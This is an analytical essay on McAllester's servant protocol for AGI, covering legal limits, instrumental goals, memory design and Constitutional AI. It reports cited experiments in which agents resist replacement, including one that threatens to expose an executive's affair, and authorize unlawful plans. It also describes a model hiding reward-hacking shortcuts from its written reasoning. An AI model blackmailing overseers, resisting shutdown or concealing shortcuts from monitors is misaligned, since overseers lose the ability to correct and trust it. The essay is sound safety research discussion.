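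The same arrangement could be dangerous in an army, because a general's servant serves the general rather than the country. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Henchmen would obey, but law-following agents would refuse because the killing would be illegal even if the president were immune from prosecution. McAllester's clause about the law gives the same protection, unless the president has first changed the law.

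The protocol also limits each person to one servant without limiting the computing power behind it. Fred's servant might run on a laptop while Steve's fills a data centre, consults a thousand copies of itself and spends the equivalent of years preparing for an afternoon's negotiation. The protocol has no rule on whether those copies count as one servant or a thousand. As it stands, it protects someone with a weaker servant about as well as the right to hire a lawyer protects a tenant against a large landlord. An employer could also require ten thousand workers to have their servants follow company instructions. Each servant would still have one master, but in practice the company would command them all. A cap on computing power per person might help, since specialised AI chips are relatively easy to detect and count, but McAllester does not propose one.

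### Whose money and power?

In the 2024 slides, McAllester raises the objection to the protocol that a servant would have the same instrumental goals as the paper-clip maker, including survival, money and power. He replies that the human principal has these instrumental goals too, so it seems appropriate for the servant to share them. If Fred wants his bakery to succeed, he also wants money for it and will be glad to have a servant that seeks it.

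This addresses the fear that the servant would compete with Fred, at least in the simplest cases, but it does nothing for Steve. If both men want the only good site in town, each servant has reason to gain influence on its master's behalf, and the better each is aligned with its master, the harder the two will compete. Across society, this could become an arms race in which each servant seeks power because the others do. McAllester has to rely on the law and the balance among servants to contain it, and both have the weaknesses already described.

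The reply is also incomplete even if we consider only Fred. He wants money as one good among many and might happily give up some of it for a quiet life, whereas the servant could use money for any request he might make. Influence over people also includes influence over Fred, so a servant whose goal is to fulfil his requests could make its task easier by persuading him to make easy ones.

The reply fails most clearly on survival. Fred's goals include his own survival, but his servant's survival matters to him only while he wants a servant. If he decides to switch it off, he no longer shares the goal that gave it a reason to keep running. Only a ranking like Herd's, with shutdown first, would ensure that his order to stop took priority over his earlier requests.

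### A conscious machine without rights

The ban on owning property and making contracts keeps a servant from building up wealth or obligations of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AGIs should instead have basic private-law rights, including the right to make contracts. They expect AGIs to have goals that people do not share, and they model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. With these rights, an AGI could trade with people and keep what it earned, so it would have something to lose from a war.

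The disagreement depends on whether the servant mission works. A machine whose only goal is to fulfil Fred's requests has no use for property, and giving it some would only create a rival interest. If the mission fails and the machine has other goals, McAllester's ban leaves it with no lawful way to pursue them. Kolt warns that legal rights could also backfire, as they sometimes have when corporations used their legal standing to shape the law for antisocial ends.

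McAllester's 2023 lecture makes it harder to defend morally the ban he proposed a year later on legally recognizing any servant as a person. In the lecture, he proposed that any system meeting the six-part definition of AGI should count as legally conscious, and he called memory a particularly important criterion. Every servant under the protocol would be an AGI and so would be conscious by the 2023 definition.

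The two proposals do not strictly contradict each other. The law already protects some beings that it does not treat as full persons, and it could forbid cruelty to servants without letting them own houses. But McAllester does not say what legal consciousness would entitle a machine to. Even modest protection might stop Fred from deleting his servant when he gets bored with it, and there seems to be little reason for the law to define legal consciousness if it brings no protection. The six abilities also concern what a system can do, and many philosophers would say a machine could have all of them without feeling anything.

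If the servants have interests that matter morally, the protocol looks much worse. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical example of beings with legal duties and no rights is enslaved people, and they wonder whether a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely. McAllester could answer that his servant, unlike a slave, wants to serve. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that this makes no difference, because designing a being with moral status to be a willing servant violates its autonomy. He compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state gives babies of a servile caste electric shocks so that they grow up hating flowers and don't waste time on them.

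In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski offers McAllester partial support by arguing that making artificial servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral but generally should not be a crime. The servant protocol goes much further than permitting such servants, since it would outlaw every other kind of AGI.

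## Building a servant's goal into a machine and checking that it is there

A law that permits only servants is of little use unless builders can give a machine a servant's goal and inspectors can confirm that it has one. McAllester sketched a way to do both in 2023 and returned to it in 2024. His design assumes a kind of machine that nobody had built, because he thought the architectures of the time were unlikely to be adequate for AGI.

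### A fixed mission and a readable memory

The design is modeled on an ordinary computer, in which a central processing unit (CPU) fetches items from a separate memory, works on them and writes the results back. McAllester suggests that the CPU might be a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Its context, the text it is working on at a given moment, would serve as the registers, which are the few slots where a CPU holds the data it is using. The memory would hold everything else, including the machine's earlier thoughts.

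An external memory is attractive partly because it could improve performance. A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and those facts go out of date. A model trained before an election may name the wrong president. A machine with an external memory could read today's newspaper and remember it. McAllester also thought it might need much less training data, because its parameters would not have to hold so many facts.

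The safety argument is that people find parameters hard to interpret, but engineers could require every memory entry to be text or to have a translation into text. An inspector could then follow the machine's "thought process" by watching what passes between memory and CPU. This works only if the text means the same thing to the machine as it does to people, which McAllester judges by entailment, or what follows from what. Suppose the memory of Fred's servant says that Fred must leave his bakery in six weeks and that the new shop will not be ready for eight. A person would conclude that Fred will be without a shop for two weeks. If the servant draws the same conclusions as people in a great many such cases, its sentences probably mean what they seem to mean.

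The mission goes in the CPU. McAllester calls fundamental goals axioms, because no fact about the world implies them, and wants the mission to be "axiomatic and immutable". The memory changes constantly, so a goal stored there would be easy to overwrite. But the CPU is the hardest part of the machine to read, so the most important goal is also the hardest to check. Fred could look in the memory and see that his servant is trying to find a cheaper supplier, but he could not see there whether it ultimately wants to serve him. A transformer has no obvious place for a mission either. Engineers could put the mission sentence at the top of the context and stop anyone from changing it, but the parameters would still determine what the machine did with it.

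McAllester also wants people to be able to edit the memory, to correct errors or control what the machine believes. But people could use such edits to get around the law. If a legislature bans a hidden fee, Fred could delete the entry recording the ban, and his servant would keep charging the fee in good faith. McAllester suggests that the law might protect the truth of a servant's beliefs, and points out that courts have always had to judge truth, but someone would still have to notice the deletion.

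### Machines that imitate people

In 2023, McAllester raised two cautions about his own scheme. Language models learn by imitating people, who often have no clear objectives and do not always do what they are told, whereas much of the literature on AI safety assumes that people can simply give an AI a goal. A model that can write like an employee has learned from diligent employees and also from those who agree to instructions and then ignore them.

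His other caution was the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil twin in the Mario games. A helpful reply could come from a cooperative character or from one pretending to be cooperative, and a model that imitates people has to allow for both. Only the pretender would make an openly deceptive remark, so once the model has made one, it tends to stay in that role, since honest remarks fit the pretender too.

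McAllester says every turn of a conversation has some chance of revealing deception. If that chance were a constant p, the chance of going n turns without revealing any would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, this is about 37% after a thousand turns, and a servant that works for months would take many more turns.

But p probably would not stay constant. A pretender would likely slip at some point in a thousand turns, so a long honest record is evidence of a sincere character. If the model updated correctly on that evidence, its total chance of flipping could never exceed the probability it initially assigned to the pretender. The length of the job would then matter less than how thoroughly training had ruled out the pretender.

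### Stating the mission in English

McAllester saw no alternative to stating goals in natural language, as people do in treaties and laws. He cited Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and collect requests that tend to draw harmful answers. One model answers a request, and then a model uses the constitution to criticise and rewrite the answer. The developers train on the request paired with the rewritten answer. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgements guide further training.

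McAllester said in 2024 that this approach worked "to some extent" but that frontier models did not use it. He seems to have been wrong about Claude, since Anthropic had published a constitution for the model in 2023. Others have extended the approach. In 2024, Huang and colleagues drew up a constitution with public input, and Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering.

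Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026. Its central aim, as quoted in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026), is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The method McAllester hoped would give a machine its master's goals is therefore now being used to give it a character and judgement of its own. It also does not produce the fixed mission he wanted. Developers use the constitution to make training examples, and after training only its influence on the parameters remains, which nobody can read back from them as a sentence.

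### Personal agents in 2026

McAllester's 2024 description of current models as servants without lasting goals fit chatbots, but it does not fit the personal agents now on sale. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta has a rival called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

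A Dot that spent a week arranging Fred's deliveries would be agentive by McAllester's definition, since it would pursue one goal through many exchanges with other people. But it might not have a fundamental goal, because its persistence might come from ordinary software that keeps giving Fred's task back to the model. The model would then take up a different task just as readily. McAllester's warning about agentive AI applies either way, because a machine that misreads an instruction does more damage when it acts on it for a week.

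These products look a lot like the servant protocol, with one agent acting for each person. But OpenAI and Meta train the agents and can change them, and a company may have commercial interests that Fred doesn't share, as the lawyer who bills by the hour does. Acting unprompted also fits poorly with the word "expressed" in McAllester's mission. If a Dot orders flour because stocks are low, it is fulfilling a request only if Fred previously asked it to keep the bakery supplied.

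### Training a subordinate model

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on McAllester's own sentence. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used Constitutional AI to compare four constitutions of ten articles each. Three were based on ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth described a "subordinate" agent, based partly on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. It told the assistant to obey "lawful and reasoned commands" and not to decide for itself which ends to pursue.

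They started from Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, which they had trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful help on 92.1% of 240 test requests about subjects such as weapons, hacking and misinformation. For each constitution, they trained one version on 500 ordinary requests and 500 dangerous ones of all kinds. In two further versions, the dangerous requests were only about harassment or only about illegal acts, to test whether the training would carry over to other subjects. The table gives the percentage of test requests that still drew a harmful response.

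| Constitution | Trained on all kinds | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

The subordinate model was the least safe of the four under every kind of training, though still far safer than the original model it was trained from. Del Pinal and colleagues also tested the models on subjects they had removed from the narrow training. After training on harassment alone, the subordinate model gave harmful help with 44.3% of requests about chemical and biological dangers, the same rate as the virtuous model. After training on illegal acts alone, it gave harmful help with 28.9% of misinformation requests, compared with 13.3% for the virtuous model and 90.7% for the original model.

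This is moderately encouraging for McAllester's proposal. A servant-like goal written in English carried over to requests that were not in the model's training, as any mission must, since nobody can list in advance everything Fred might ask. But it carried over less well than most of the alternatives. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a perspective may generalise poorly if the model did not learn it clearly during its initial training on human text. This would fit McAllester's caution about imitation, because human writing probably contains few people with no goals of their own. A simpler explanation is that a model told to accept the user's judgement has less reason to refuse the user.

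They also tested whether the models had taken on the intended character, using 360 statements such as "I should listen to direction from my superiors". The two narrowly trained subordinate models gave deferential answers to 68.3% and 63.3% of the 60 items on authority, up from 56.7% for the original. The broadly trained one did so for only 33.3%. It rarely rejected deference outright (5% of the time, against 40% for the original) but hedged on most of the items, so a master would learn little about its loyalty by questioning it.

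### Obedience and harmful orders

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal and colleagues compared the virtuous and subordinate constitutions in larger models that could take actions. Their main tests used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B as an email agent in fictional companies.

In one test the inbox revealed a decision about the agent, for example that the company would replace it or require approval for its actions. The subordinate version acted against the decision in 29.3% of 2,400 responses, the virtuous version in 51.2%, and a version trained only to be helpful in 54.3%. In the most extreme case, the virtuous agent learned that the executive in charge of wiping it was having an affair and threatened to expose him. But the count also includes responses in which the agent only argued or asked the company to reconsider. A good servant might do either before obeying, so these figures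 overstate the resistance that should worry a master.

In another test, a company's leadership had overruled an expert's written warning that a plan was unlawful or unsafe. The agent's task was to send the authorization, but it could always object instead. One plan took money unlawfully from drivers' wages, and another exported a toxic chemical on a certificate that failed verification. The subordinate version sent the authorization in 63.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for the virtuous version and 17.5% for the helpful one. More training on the subordinate constitution made this worse: a version trained on half as many examples sent it in 56.1% of cases.

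The same trade-off appeared when they further trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant that was already fairly safe. Training on a thousand subordinate examples cut its agreement with statements favouring power and independence from 32.3% to 14.6%, but raised its rate of harmful responses from 3.8% to 21.7%. Adding a servant's goal to an existing assistant can therefore undo some of its safety training.

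One side result favors McAllester's proposal. Del Pinal and colleagues trained another version on a one-sentence constitution, such as "Be virtuous", and it authorized the harmful plans only 8.7% of the time, almost the same rate as with ten full articles. A one-sentence mission is apparently enough when the model already has a rich representation of what the sentence means. It is not yet clear whether models have an equally rich representation of lawful service.

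The subordinate agent in both papers has a constitution that gives its purpose as "effective service to humanity", though one of the constitution's articles also names the user as the authority whose guidance the agent should accept. McAllester's servant has one named master and no duty to humanity beyond the law. In the wage case, the subordinate agent could have refused for the sake of the drivers' welfare, but it still authorized the deduction 70.7% of the time. A servant of the executive would have only the law as a reason to refuse. McAllester puts the law first in his mission, which may help, but the subordinate constitution also referred to lawful commands, and this evidently did not stop the model. In another case, the company launched a drug despite an unconfirmed safety signal. It is not obvious that any law forbade this, so McAllester's servant might have to send the authorization.

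Serving one person also changes what counts as good behaviour under pressure. In a third test, someone who might plausibly have authority tried over several turns to talk the agent into giving up control or resources. The subordinate version averaged 3.85 and the virtuous one 5.95 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more resistance. Giving way is reassuring in an agent that serves people in general. Fred's servant should give way to Fred, but not to Steve just because he sounds official.

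### Reading the servant's thoughts

McAllester says that a master should have access to the servant's thoughts, and that the servant's goals should give it no reason to object. This is sensible, because a machine with no interests that compete with its master's has nothing to hide from him. The closest thing to such thoughts in current models is the written reasoning they produce before answering. Google's experience shows that this reasoning can become less informative even when nobody intends it.

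Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says the run was small and not part of any product. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report says that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about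 as often as before.

McAllester's condition would not have prevented this. Training rewarded the model for leaving certain words out, so it did not need a secret interest to do so. Suppose Fred reads his servant's thoughts and complains about any he dislikes, and the developer uses his complaints for training. The servant may then learn to write thoughts that Fred likes. Masters may therefore read the thoughts, but developers should not train on them. This is Google's stated policy, but McAllester's protocol contains no such rule.

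The result also bears on his memory design. If a shortcut appears in the solution but not in the reasoning, the model worked it out without writing it down. Likewise, an inspector watching the traffic to memory would miss any plan the CPU could complete without using memory, so the design is safest when the CPU can't plan much without taking notes. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because no benchmark yet measured this ability.

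### Whether tests on weak machines carry over

McAllester's 2014 case for testing the mission early depended on a period in which machines would be too weak to be dangerous. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals in its models was low. METR's best guess in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) was that the claim was right, which suggests that the safe period had not yet ended.

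But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is awkward for McAllester, because a safe period is useful as a test bed only if tests can distinguish a loyal servant from one that could not get away with disloyalty. If Fred's servant has never emptied his bank account, it may be for either reason, but only loyalty would still protect him from a more capable servant.

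The results for subordinate models transferred only partly from one current system to another. Del Pinal and colleagues repeated their office tests on Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters. The subordinate version again acted against decisions about itself less often than the virtuous one (20.2% against 42.5%) and again authorized more harmful plans (82.9% against 63.3%). But the effect of subordinate training differed greatly in size between the models. On the Qwen model, it had raised the rate of harmful authorizations from the helpful version's 17.5% to 63.0%. On Mistral Large, the helpful version was already at 78.2%, and the further rise was too small to distinguish from chance. An engineer who had tested only one of these models would have badly misjudged the other, and both are much weaker than the machines McAllester wants to make safe.

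McAllester's memory design could make early tests somewhat more informative. If engineers can edit what a machine believes, they can make a weak servant falsely believe that nobody is watching and that it has access to Fred's accounts, then see what it does. This would test its loyalty before it faces real temptation. The test would work only while the servant could not detect the planted beliefs, and a more capable servant would probably be better at detecting them.
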